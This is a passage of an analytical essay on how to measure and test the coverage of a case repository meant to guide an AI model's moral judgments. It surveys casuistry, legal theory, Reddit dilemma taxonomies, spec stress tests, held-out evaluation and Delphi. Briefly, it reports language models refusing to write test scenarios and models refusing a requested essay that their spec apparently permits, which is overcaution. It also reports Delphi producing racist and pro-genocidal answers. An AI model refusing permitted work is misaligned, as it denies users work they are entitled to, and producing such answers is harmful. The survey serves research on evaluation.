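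Strong particularism is a more serious objection. If no precedent can force a verdict, any reported share of situations with forced outcomes is wrong, even for last quarter's logs. Reviewers could still count the situations for which they found a helpful precedent, because they can look at each situation as a whole, as Dancy recommends. But that count would measure how often the repository informs a judgment, not how often it settles one.

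### Casuists and paradigm cases

Casuists accept much of the sceptical case but still use collections of cases. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, both had worked with a US national commission on research involving human subjects. Its members often agreed about particular kinds of research but gave different principles as their reasons.

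On Jonsen and Toulmin's account, a paradigm case creates a presumption that holds unless exceptional circumstances rebut it. Someone facing a new situation first decides which paradigms are relevant. Difficulties arise when a paradigm fits ambiguously or two paradigms support opposite conclusions. Occasionally, the facts behind a paradigm change so much that people have to rethink it, as they might when a whole family shares an assistant's memory. People hold the resulting conclusions with varying degrees of confidence, and no formula combines the considerations.

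A presumption resembles a default reason, but Dancy and the casuists disagree about paradigms. Dancy compares knowing what cruelty can contribute to a situation with knowing how to use the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without comparing either to a core use. He writes that there need be "no limited set of paradigm cases". Jonsen and Toulmin think a modest number of paradigms, extended by analogy, has been enough for people to reason well in practice. A repository that worked as they describe could be much smaller than a full grid.

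Casuistry suggests a different kind of coverage report. Suppose the confidences repository has two paradigms: the assistant should keep a harmless secret if it has promised to, and it should warn someone whose life is in danger. Reviewers could sort 100 new situations by how these paradigms apply.

| How the paradigms apply | Situations |
|---|---|
| One clearly applies | 64 |
| One applies, but only ambiguously | 19 |
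| Both apply and they conflict | 12 |
| Neither applies | 5 |

Only the five situations in the last row lack a paradigm. Adding paradigms would not necessarily help with the 12 conflicts, because there the assistant needs a case that shows how to weigh the two sides. A single figure of 95% or 64% would not show this difference.

The method depends heavily on where the paradigms come from. The bioethicist John Arras, who was sympathetic to casuistry, worried in 1991 that it might simply reflect a society's existing conventions and overlook issues the society had not learned to see as moral problems. If nobody thinks children's secrets are worth protecting, no paradigm will concern them, and reviewers who share that attitude will sort a child's secret under "one clearly applies".

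### Whether the law has gaps

Hart and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed about whether the stored material could ever fail to settle a case. For Hart, a rule has a core of clear applications and a surrounding area where its words don't settle whether it applies. A judge who decides a dispute in that area uses discretion and makes new law. Caputo quotes Hart's view that courts then have to strike a balance between competing interests. On Hart's account, the law had a real gap before the judge's decision.

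Dworkin replied in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that law includes principles as well as rules. His best-known example is Riggs v. Palmer, an 1889 New York case about a young man who poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In Dworkin's view, the judges were applying law that already existed. He later argued that a complex legal system almost always contains a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify its past decisions. He accepted that ties were possible but expected them to be very rare.

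The two-case repository illustrates the disagreement between Dworkin and Hart. Its verdicts on the flatmate and the divorcing husband do not settle whether the assistant should tell an employer about a man's insulin. One principle that fits both verdicts is that danger to life outweighs everything else, which favours telling the employer. Another is that the assistant should never inform someone who could use the information against the person who confided it, which favours silence. Dworkin would ask which principle better justifies the stored verdicts morally, and say that the repository already contained the answer that principle gives. Hart would say that the editors have to make a new decision.

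Caputo cites a legal example from Dworkin with the same structure. In McLoughlin v O'Brian, a woman claimed damages for the shock of seeing her injured family in hospital after a road accident she had not witnessed. The precedents were consistent with more than one ruling, so a judge needed some other basis for choosing. In a postscript published in 1994, Hart accepted that judges in this position must reason from the existing law as far as it goes, but he still maintained that the law is incomplete and that judges fill its gaps.

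If Dworkin's claim also holds for moral repositories, the share of situations with a right answer is close to 100% for any reasonably rich collection. That share would then be no use for comparing two collections or deciding which case to add. But Dworkin made his claim about mature legal systems, which have thousands of decisions and a constitution to interpret, and a repository of 40 cases has much less.

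Editors could measure agreement between interpreters without settling the dispute. They could give several interpreters the stored cases and a set of open situations, ask each to work out alone what the cases imply, and record how often they agree. Hart would expect the interpreters to disagree where the cases don't determine an answer, and Dworkin would say that one of them may still be right. Either way, if many of them disagreed about the employer, the editors would have a reason to ask the experts for a verdict on him.

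## Whether a list of moral situation types can be completed

One way to measure relative coverage is to compare the collection with a list of the types of moral situation that people face. An editor could then look for types that have no case and ask the experts about those. But if the list is incomplete, a repository could hold a case of every listed type and still have gaps. Several teams have compiled such lists, mostly from what people post online, and some have checked whether anything was missing.

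### Twenty-nine types from one forum

The most thorough attempt is *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025). It uses 369,161 posts written between 2018 and 2021 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they have done and strangers tell them whether they were in the wrong.

Three of the researchers read about 400 randomly selected posts and wrote down a name, a definition and examples for each kind of dilemma they noticed. The team then coded another 100 posts independently, discussed their disagreements and added missing types. The final list has 29 types, each describing something one person may have done to another. In "secret violation", for instance, person A may be revealing person B's secret, and in "allowed harm", A may be failing to prevent harm to B. To make the list easier to read, the team grouped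 the types under six themes, such as honesty and relational obligation. The grouping is fairly loose, and stealing, for example, appears under social norms in the published table but under fairness in the methods section.

Next, 1,227 online participants read 5,090 of the posts and marked every type that applied. The researchers trained a language model, RoBERTa, on these labels and used it to assign types to the remaining 364,071 posts. The most common type, "relational transgression", appeared in 44.2% of posts, while "privacy violation" appeared in 2.3%. A type's frequency was a poor predictor of how harshly people judged it. "Secret violation" was the rarest type in a pilot study, at 3.3% of posts, but it was among the types the forum's readers condemned most.

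### How well the researchers tested the list

In the pilot, 79 students each read ten posts. They could choose as many of the 29 types as they liked, or choose "other" and describe the dilemma in their own words. They chose "other" in 0.04% of about 2,500 choices, which is apparently just once. Participants in the larger study chose "other" 0.3% of the time, or roughly 145 times in 48,171 choices.

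These figures show that readers rarely felt that nothing on the list applied, but a list can achieve this simply by having broad types. "Relational transgression" means that A does something B disapproves of within a relationship, and "relational omission" means that A fails to do something B wants or expects. Together, they could cover most quarrels between people who know each other. A list with only the entries "did something objectionable" and "failed to do something expected" would probably also leave very few posts under "other". In the pilot, choosing "other" also took more effort, because readers had to write an answer instead of ticking a box.

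Yudkin and colleagues also checked whether readers agreed on which types a post fit. Each post usually had three or four readers, and it counted as having reached consensus if at least two of them chose the same type. In the larger study, 88.2% of posts met this standard. The standard is fairly easy to meet because readers chose 2.76 types per post on average. If three readers each picked three of the 29 types at random, at least two of them would share a type about 66% of the time. Readers therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but they could still have disagreed considerably about what a post was about.

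The remaining 364,071 posts provide no further evidence that the list is complete. The researchers dropped the "other" responses before training the model, partly because they expected such a mixed group to be hard for a model to recognise. The model could therefore only assign posts to the 29 types. It gives useful estimates of how common each type is, but it would have spread posts of any thirtieth type across those 29.

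The researchers could easily have missed a rare type. If a type occurs in one post in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 posts contained it. The full collection would contain about 370 examples, but the 5,090 coded posts would contain only about five, which could have gone unnoticed among 145 choices of "other". The researchers were looking for the most common types and had planned to drop any that appeared in under 1% of the pilot posts, though none fell below that threshold. That policy is sensible for describing everyday life, but less so for a moral repository, because rare situations can be grave.

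### The check on 510 Americans

Reddit users are younger than the general population, and a forum with that name may attract a certain kind of story. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked a sample of Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry whether they were in the wrong. They excluded 40 people whose answers were too short or came from ChatGPT, which left 510 descriptions. Another 144 people sorted these into the 29 types.

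The types that were common on Reddit were mostly common here too, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of frequencies. But the most common type here was "unintended harm", whereas on Reddit it was relational transgression. For nearly all descriptions (98.6%), a reader thought at least one type fitted "very well" or better. So the list reflects more than what Reddit users like to argue about.

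The check was weaker as a test of completeness, because the coders worked from the same 29 types and a correlation between frequencies compares only types already on the list. With 510 descriptions, the researchers also had little chance of finding rare types that the forum lacked. Both groups mostly described their own conduct. In 89% of the Reddit posts, the writer was the person who might have done wrong, so far fewer stories came from people who had been wronged.

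Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about severe wrongs or bizarre situations, because they studied mild, ordinary dilemmas. They also expect moral life to differ outside rich Western societies, and do not claim that their list covers everyone's dilemmas.

### Forty-seven topics from the same forum

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) had earlier drawn up a very different list from the same forum in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. It produced 70 clusters from 102,998 posts. Six of the researchers examined the clusters' main words and sample posts, and three of them proposed a name for each cluster. They agreed on the exact wording for 17 clusters, chose between similar names for another 41, and needed discussion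 to name nine. The remaining three, which held 6.5% of the posts, never received a name. Merging clusters with the same name left 47 topics, including family, money, pets, religion and roommates.

The researchers chose the number of clusters themselves. A standard statistical test favoured about 40, but some of the resulting clusters held more than 15% of all posts and had uninformative keywords, so the researchers used 70. They also tried other methods, and report in an appendix to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* that clusters from sentence embeddings matched the rest least well. One embedding cluster, about friends, dating and feelings, corresponded to several clusters from the main method.

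The researchers asked 285 people to check the topics on individual posts. Each person saw a post with the four topics that the method ranked highest and could reject them all. People rejected all four in 5.4% of answers about new posts. When the researchers replaced two of the four topics with random ones, the rate rose to 9.5%.

Both lists therefore account for over 90% of the forum but have almost nothing in common. The 29 types describe what someone may have done wrong, and the 47 topics describe what the story is about. An editor can see the difference by sorting three situations about things told in confidence under both lists.

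| What the assistant does after promising secrecy | Likely types | Likely topics |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a brother that his sister has stopped her heart medication | secret violation, broken promise | family |
| Tells a brother about his own surprise party | secret violation, broken promise | family, celebrations |
| Says nothing to the brother about the heart medication | concealment, allowed harm | family |

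The 29 types group the medication and the party together, although most people would want the assistant to treat them differently. The 47 topics separate these two but group telling with staying silent. A repository could cover all 47 topics without a case about revealing a secret, or all 29 types without a case about religion.

The two lists answer different questions, so both could be right. But the existence of both shows that leaving few posts unsorted is weak evidence for any particular list. Someone could sort the same posts by the emotions in them, or by who holds power over whom, and probably leave few unsorted as well. Using both lists at once would give 29 × 47 = 1,363 combinations. Adding the 41 relationships that Yudkin and colleagues identified, such as mother, boyfriend and manager, would give 55,883.

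Nguyen and colleagues found that most posts need at least two topics to describe them, so they counted pairs. The 47 topics make 1,081 pairs, and only 33 of these had no posts. By the standard of pairwise testing, the forum covers 97% of its own topic pairs. But 685 pairs had fewer than 50 posts, and posts about the same pair, such as restaurants and music, could raise many different moral questions.

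The researchers describe their topics as "neither exhaustive nor fine-grained". They found no topic for the medical dilemmas common in television dramas, and none for travel, although posts about travel appear under vacation, work and money. The mix of topics also changed with the season. In the last three days of 2019, posts about family and celebrations became more common, and posts about school and driving became less so.

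### Gaps that a theory can reveal

Another way to find omissions is to compare a list with a theory. Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). If these five covered all moral concerns, the 29 types should fit within them.

Most of the dilemma types matched the moral foundations only weakly. Yudkin and colleagues used a dictionary of moral words to measure how strongly each post expressed each foundation. The strongest correlation, between "distributive fairness" and the fairness foundation, was only 0.29. For secret violation, privacy violation, "misrepresentation" (lying) and several other types, no correlation reached 0.1. The researchers conclude that the foundations do not capture the variety of everyday dilemmas.

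The dictionary may explain part of this result. Nguyen and colleagues used a different dictionary for the same five foundations, and 43% of the forum's winning verdicts contained none of its words. In one of these verdicts, a commenter criticised an employer for firing a man soon after his parents died, without warning him or giving him a chance to improve. That criticism is plainly about fairness. A low correlation could therefore mean that the theory lacks a category, or that the dictionary's words don't capture a category the theory already has.

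The comparison also reveals a gap in the list, since none of the 29 types is about purity. A quarrel over whether a couple should live together before marriage would presumably go under relational transgression, along with quarrels over who should do the laundry. Someone who started from the theory would have looked for purity, but might have missed the three types about feelings, such as feeling an emotion one ought not to feel.

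Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, needed dilemmas about all five moral foundations to test whether a model's answers to a questionnaire about the foundations predicted the advice it gave. DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, had too few about authority and purity. To fill the gap, they took questions from the moral foundations questionnaire, used embeddings to find the 50 most similar posts for each question on two Reddit advice forums, and had GPT-4o rewrite the posts as dilemmas. One of the researchers then removed unsuitable ones.

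Their final set had 60 dilemmas about authority, 44 about purity, 43 each about fairness and loyalty, and 37 about care. The 104 about authority and purity, almost half of the 227, came from the search for missing kinds. This is encouraging for editors because it shows they can fill a gap quickly once they have a name for it. However, the new dilemmas may not cover purity well. The published example is about a family friend who refuses to shower, which is rather different from questions about chastity or sacred places.

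Psychologists have also proposed taxonomies of situations in general, not specifically moral ones. In *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS* (2014), John Rauthmann and colleagues describe situations by eight characteristics: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. In *CAPTION-ing the Situation* (2017), Scott Parrigon and colleagues started from the adjectives people use for situations and arrived at seven characteristics: complexity, adversity, positive valence, typicality, importance, humour and negative valence. Both lists include adversity and the positive and negative sides of a situation, which suggests that these are not just products of one method.

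These taxonomies leave no situation out, because every situation gets a score on every characteristic, even if the score is zero. The scores must still distinguish situations that call for different verdicts, and for confidences they probably would not do so reliably. If a man's brother and his employer each ask about his insulin, the two situations could get similar scores for duty, adversity and negativity, although only one of the two people may be entitled to an answer.

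### Conflicts between 3,307 values

A team can list values instead of situations, then generate situations in which two of the values conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* to look for gaps in the written specifications for how AI models should behave. They used a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had extracted from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Some of the values are as specific as "diplomatic cooperation".

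The team drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write a user question for each pair that would force a trade-off between the two. The models also wrote two slanted versions of each question, in which the user already favours one of the values. In one question, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the team had over 410,000 scenarios. They then used k-center selection on the scenarios' embeddings to keep about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

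A list of 3,307 values has 5,466,471 possible pairs, so 150,000 draws cover at most 2.7% of them. But the original list also sorts the values into 26 broader categories, which make only 325 pairs. The draws average more than 400 for each of these pairs, so the scenarios probably cover nearly all of them. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of just 16 values, which other researchers had condensed from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published. That list has 120 pairs, which would be easy to cover completely. As with counts of situations, the percentage covered depends on how finely the values are divided.

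A pair of values is also less specific than a situation. When Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to choose between two values in the abstract, with "depends" and "equal preference" also allowed, the models gave one of those two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Knowing that privacy conflicts with protection is not enough to decide whether to tell the brother about the medication, so a repository would need several cases for many of the pairs.

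Zhang and colleagues did not try to prove that their list of values was complete. They looked for scenarios on which models disagree, reasoning that a clear specification should lead the models trained on it to similar answers. The procedure was as follows:

1. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each question.
2. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), for both values in the pair.
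3. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and took the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.
4. They selected scenarios with a disagreement of at least 1.5, which means that at least two models differed by three points or more.

More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. To find out whether this indicated gaps, the team examined five OpenAI models trained to follow OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models read the specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. Counting answers the judges found ambiguous as failures, all five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

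If five models give varied answers and none is acceptable, the specification's requirements may conflict. The researchers found such conflicts in, for example, requests for risky information, where refusing would breach the instruction to assume good intentions and answering would breach the safety rules. Disagreement between models is therefore useful for choosing which situations to send to the experts, and it doesn't require a list of situation types.

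It is much less reliable as a measure of how many gaps remain, because the judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and their overall agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection were enough for an answer to fail, the 9.7% would become 49.4%. Some of the disagreements were informative, though. For example, the judges could not agree on whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution at a parent's request counts as factually accurate.

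Models can also agree where there is a gap. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers think conflicts with the specification's instruction to present any point of view. A search based on disagreement would miss this case. In other scenarios the models disagreed but all complied with the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused and others suggested safer ways to stay protected. The specification allowed both answers and did not indicate that one was better.

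### Omissions in the same places

Several of the lists described so far are weakest on the same subjects, even though they were made by different methods. The forum's moderators prohibit posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such conflicts can be moral and that their data exclude them. The same rules presumably shaped the 29 types, which came from the same forum.

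Later researchers can narrow a list further. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment with 135 of the forum's dilemmas. It starts from the 47 topics but keeps only 32, leaving out those that were rare or might make participants uncomfortable. That suits an experiment, but a developer who used the shorter list to plan a repository would also omit those topics, perhaps without knowing why they were missing.

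Language models introduce a similar bias when they write the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues could have had 450,000 scenarios from 150,000 pairs and three versions of each question. They lost up to 40,000 (9%) because a model refused to write the question or failed to finish it. They note that this left genuine biological and chemical risks underrepresented. The models' safety training therefore removed some of the scenarios in which a gap in the specification could do the most harm.

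These omissions matter more than their number suggests because combining similar lists would not fill them, as it could if each list left things out at random. A second list from the forum would still leave out violence, and more scenarios from a cautious model would still leave out poisons. A developer would need sources that routinely deal with grave matters, such as hospital ethics committees, crisis lines or the complaints against professionals that could reveal spec bugs.

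### When to stop coding

Qualitative researchers traditionally use saturation to decide when a list is finished. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed that researchers stop collecting material for a category when new material adds nothing to it, a point they called theoretical saturation. Researchers now often use "saturation" to mean the point at which further coding yields no new types.

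By that standard, the 29 types were not saturated after 400 posts, since the team still added terms in response to the next 100. The low use of "other" in later posts suggests that the list was close to saturated. But even if the last 100 posts had produced no new types, the chance that the next post needs one could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

Saturation also depends on how finely the coder divides the material into categories. Before they turned to statistics, Nguyen and colleagues tried to label 60 posts by hand. Each of the six researchers read 20 posts, and their labels agreed only about 30% of the time. Some used a few broad labels, and others used many detailed ones. One researcher then tried to add categories missing from the sample, but soon gave up hope of completing the list. If "school" is a category, so are gyms, shops, restaurants and churches, and nobody could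 tell how common each would be.

Someone who labelled all of these "public places" would reach saturation within a few posts, while someone who named each place separately might not reach it after 10,000 posts. A claim of saturation is therefore informative only if the list is reported with it.

The people who compile a list are also poorly placed to notice that it is incomplete. After reading 400 posts, they have learned to see dilemmas as the types they have already named, so an unfamiliar post is likely to remind them of one. An editor could reduce this problem by asking somebody who has not seen the list to describe each dilemma in a new batch in their own words. A colleague would then check which descriptions match no type on the list. The editor could also apply the estimators of unseen kinds to these descriptions, provided that the batches are random samples.

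### Comparing independent lists

The forum lists cannot show whether different people would arrive at the same types, because one team listed subjects and the other listed possible wrongs. A fair comparison would give two or more teams the same question, the same population and roughly the same level of detail. For confidences, the question might be "What could make it wrong for the assistant to disclose this, or wrong to stay silent?" Each team would work from its own random sample and not see any other team's list until all the lists were finished. A separate group would then decide which entries match.

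The overlap gives a rough idea of what both teams missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for types:

estimated number of types = (types on list A × types on list B) / types on both lists

Suppose one team lists 30 types and the other lists 32, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 32 / 24 = 40. Together the teams found 38, so about two are missing. If only 12 types were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80. The teams would have found 50 of them, leaving about 30 undiscovered.

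This calculation assumes that finding a type does not make the other team more or less likely to find it, and that all types are equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Both teams will list the common types and miss the rare ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two teams of American psychologists might also overlook the same things, so the teams should differ in profession and culture as well as in their samples. A nurse, a divorce lawyer and a teacher would probably each add something about secrets that the other two had not considered. A large overlap between lists from teams this different would be much stronger evidence of completeness than a low rate of "other".

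The types would also have to be narrow enough that a verdict on one situation is a good guide to others of the same type. Secret violation is too broad, because it includes both the surprise party and the heart medication. Editors could split it by whether anyone is in danger, then by who is asking, then by the confider's age. But each split creates types that may have no examples in the sample, so making the list more useful also makes it harder to complete. The evidence so far supports, at most, the claim that a team can nearly complete a broad list of common dilemmas from one source. Nobody has yet shown this for a list detailed enough to decide cases.

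## Whether tests on new situations can replace a coverage measure

If nobody can complete a list detailed enough to decide cases, the editors of a repository could test how well it works instead of measuring what it contains. They would give an AI system held-out situations, which are situations deliberately kept out of the repository, and compare its answers with people's. Unlike competence in older case-based systems, this approach allows for a system that judges a situation well even when no stored case applies. A language model may do so because it has absorbed a great deal of moral opinion from its training data, and if it always did, gaps in the repository would hardly matter.

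### Five ways to hold situations out

A good score is stronger evidence when the test situations differ more from what the system has already seen. The editors of the confidences repository could choose the test situations in five ways.

| Held out | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Set aside 10 of the 40 cases by lot | The system handles more of the same |
| By whole category | Set aside every case in which an employer asks | It can manage without cases about one kind of asker |
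| By date | Use situations that arrived after the newest case | It keeps up with changes in what users bring |
| By source | Use complaints to a hospital when the cases came from a forum | It copes with other people's problems and ways of telling them |
| By deliberate novelty | Ask someone to write situations unlike any stored case | It copes with some things the editors had not met |

The easiest test to arrange is a random split of one pool of cases into stored cases and test situations. It is also the easiest to pass, because both sets lack any kind of situation that the pool lacks.

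Holding out a whole category of cases comes closest to testing whether gaps matter, because it creates a gap on purpose. If the system judges requests from employers equally well with and without the employer cases, the empty employer cells on the grid are less of a worry. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a similar split, using pairs of topics chosen to be as far apart in meaning as possible. The researchers trained models on prompts about harassment and tested them on chemical and biological topics, then did the same with illegal activity and misinformation. But editors can hold out only the categories they have thought of, and a system's success with requests from employers is weak evidence that it will judge requests from children well.

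### How leakage spoils a test

A held-out situation has leaked if it or a close copy is already in the repository or the system's training data, in which case the score partly measures memory.

Random splits are especially unreliable when a repository contains variations on the same story. Suppose the 40 cases were ten seed cases with four versions of each, and the editors held out ten cases at random. Any held-out case would have a 99% chance of leaving at least one of its three siblings in the repository. The editors can prevent this by holding out all four versions of a seed together. Systems that look up precedents also need a rule against retrieving the test item itself. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives a model the five past decisions nearest to a message and excludes the message's own entry, but that rule would not remove a near-copy posted by someone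 else.

Category labels can leak too, since a prompt filed under harassment may also be about poison. The researchers who used the harassment split checked for this and reported two contaminated prompts out of 700 for that pair and none out of 700 for the other. Splits by source fail when two collections share an origin, as when one team built its dataset by rewriting another's.

The standard way to keep test cases out of a model's training data is to use cases that appeared after the training cut-off. To find dilemmas that the models they tested could not have memorised, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 22,451 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" dated July to December 2024, after the training cut-off of the GPT models at the time. Models might still recognise the forum's style and recall how its readers usually vote. The researchers therefore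 had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum, and discarded every post that it flagged even once. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts.

The drawback of these precautions is that they keep only the dilemmas that least resemble posts from the forum, and those may be unusual in substance as well as style. The protection is also temporary. A developer who trains a model on text from 2025 may include the original posts, so the 1,618 dilemmas would no longer be safely held out for that model. A recent post can also describe a situation that isn't new. For example, other people had probably posted about an uninvited sister-in-law before someone did so in September 2024.

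Similarly, once a developer trains on the failures revealed by tests written to be novel, those tests can no longer measure how the system handles unfamiliar situations.

### Delphi on unfamiliar situations

The best-documented early attempt to test moral judgment on new situations was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Its makers trained it to predict what people in the United States would say about short descriptions such as "helping a friend spread fake news". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, held 1.7 million judgments. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced Delphi, all of them came from existing datasets, and the team left the crowd workers' judgments unchanged.

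*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal account, reports that Delphi matched the crowd workers on 92.8% of held-out items from the Norm Bank. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, matched them on 79.5%. Both systems are now old. But the held-out items came from the same sources as the training items. By Jiang and colleagues' count, the Social Chemistry dataset supplied about 1.5 million of the judgments, and Moral Stories, which builds on it, supplied another 144,000. Together they make up roughly 97% of the Norm Bank.

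The team also varied how much of the training data Delphi saw. Its accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 1,700 examples, and 93.2% with all of it. Removing so much data must have opened a huge number of gaps, yet it lowered accuracy by only 6.3 percentage points. The model may have been able to fill most of the gaps, or most test items may have been so easy that the gaps barely affected the score. A random split cannot distinguish between these explanations. The extra data also nearly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%, which would matter a great deal if the errors it removed were the serious ones.

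The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on a mixture of bare actions, such as "speaking", and actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of bare actions seven times larger. This suggests that ten cases in different circumstances may be more useful to a repository than seventy plain ones, though Jiang and colleagues trained a model on their examples rather than having it look them up.

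The team tested Delphi beyond the Norm Bank by writing 259 situations that added layers of context to simple actions. For example, ignoring a phone call became ignoring a call from parents who had abandoned you. Whenever the added context made people's judgments harsher or milder, Delphi's moved in the same direction. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%. In a separate test, Delphi trained on 100 examples from one collection of hate speech and outperformed the best rival system on a different collection.

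A systematic grid revealed a weakness in Delphi that its overall score did not show. The researchers crossed 213 social identities with 38 human rights, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. It rejected none of the statements about gender or sexual orientation, but 6.07% of those about socioeconomic status, including poor and homeless people. The researchers could see this pattern because they had made identity a dimension of the test. Delphi also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

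Members of the public found other failures without using a grid. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the website soon drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from Delphi, and that its makers added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Because these visitors were looking for bad answers, their results don't show how often ordinary users would have met one. But Delphi could score 92.8% and still make errors that hardly any person would make.

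Jiang and colleagues then collected judgments on questions that Delphi had got wrong in the public demonstration, including trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good", which the Norm Bank under-represented. Retraining with these judgments reduced the failures on the human rights grid from 1.3% to 0.7%. Gaps in the Norm Bank had evidently contributed to the failures, and the researchers learned about many of these gaps from the public's questions.

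Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, doubt that any held-out score could establish what Delphi's makers wanted. They point out that the method needs a representative sample of all situations that call for moral judgment, and that it is unclear what would make a sample representative. In their view, even a model that did well on held-out data would only mimic the judgments its contributors gave at the time. Moral norms change through debate and dissent, so a test based on majority opinion would mark a justified dissenter wrong. Jiang and colleagues present the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that tells users what is wrong makes moral claims, whatever its makers intended.

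### Giving a model precedents to follow

Delphi learned from its examples during training, whereas a repository's users look cases up. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang tested case lookup on two tasks: deciding whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, as two groups of raters would. They split each dataset at random, using 10% as past cases and another 10% for testing.

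1. An embedding model found the 15 past cases nearest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) marked each as a relevant precedent or not.
3. The most common decision among the relevant precedents became the decision in the new case, with ties going to the nearest precedent.

For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written guidelines. Decisions based on precedents were significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the language model. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, whose moderators tolerated a lot of ambiguous content. Some samples were very small. The human result for r/Coronavirus, for instance, rests on a single batch of ten comments.

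The precedents helped mainly when they were binding. Participants also made their own decisions after reading the past cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines. The pattern reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat guideline-based ones by 20 points. A held-out score therefore depends on how the system uses its precedents as well as on which ones it has.

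Chen and Zhang also varied the number of precedents retrieved, from 1 to 15. Accuracy levelled off at three in one group and at five in another, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. With very few precedents, sometimes none of the retrieved cases supported the right answer. That problem disappeared as the number grew, but finding a supporting case is a weak test of coverage when there are only two possible decisions. If "keep" and "remove" were equally common and the cases were drawn at random, all 15 would have the same decision only about once in 16,000 tries. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the collection, so it cannot show how accuracy would fall if whole kinds of comment were missing.

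In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how closely the precedents resembled the request. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as the refund rules of Steam, a video game store, and wrote requests that were close calls under them. For each of 65 requests, they gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the policy, the request and three past cases. In one request, a customer wanted a refund after an update removed a game's advertised co-operative mode. When the model was given three similar cases marked as denied, it never approved the request in six attempts. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the request all six times.

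Across the 65 requests, this change raised approvals by about 43 percentage points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. This supports measures that require a close match, because a repository that merely has a case under every heading may have little effect on the decisions.

But a close precedent helps only if its verdict is right, and a distance measure counts it as coverage even when the verdict is wrong. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, cases whose facts supported approval made the model less likely to approve the new request than cases whose facts supported denial did, by 26.2 points in the main experiment. A customer who had played for three hours may simply have looked worse next to three who had played for under two. The effect was about as strong on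 requests that human judges would approve as on those they would deny, so it does not seem to have corrected the model's judgments, although the estimates are imprecise. Adding a sound case to a repository could therefore make the system judge a neighbouring situation worse. Counting cases would not reveal this, but a held-out test could. The experiment used refunds and claims chosen to be borderline, so the effects may be smaller on moral cases and on easier ones.

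### Training with reasons

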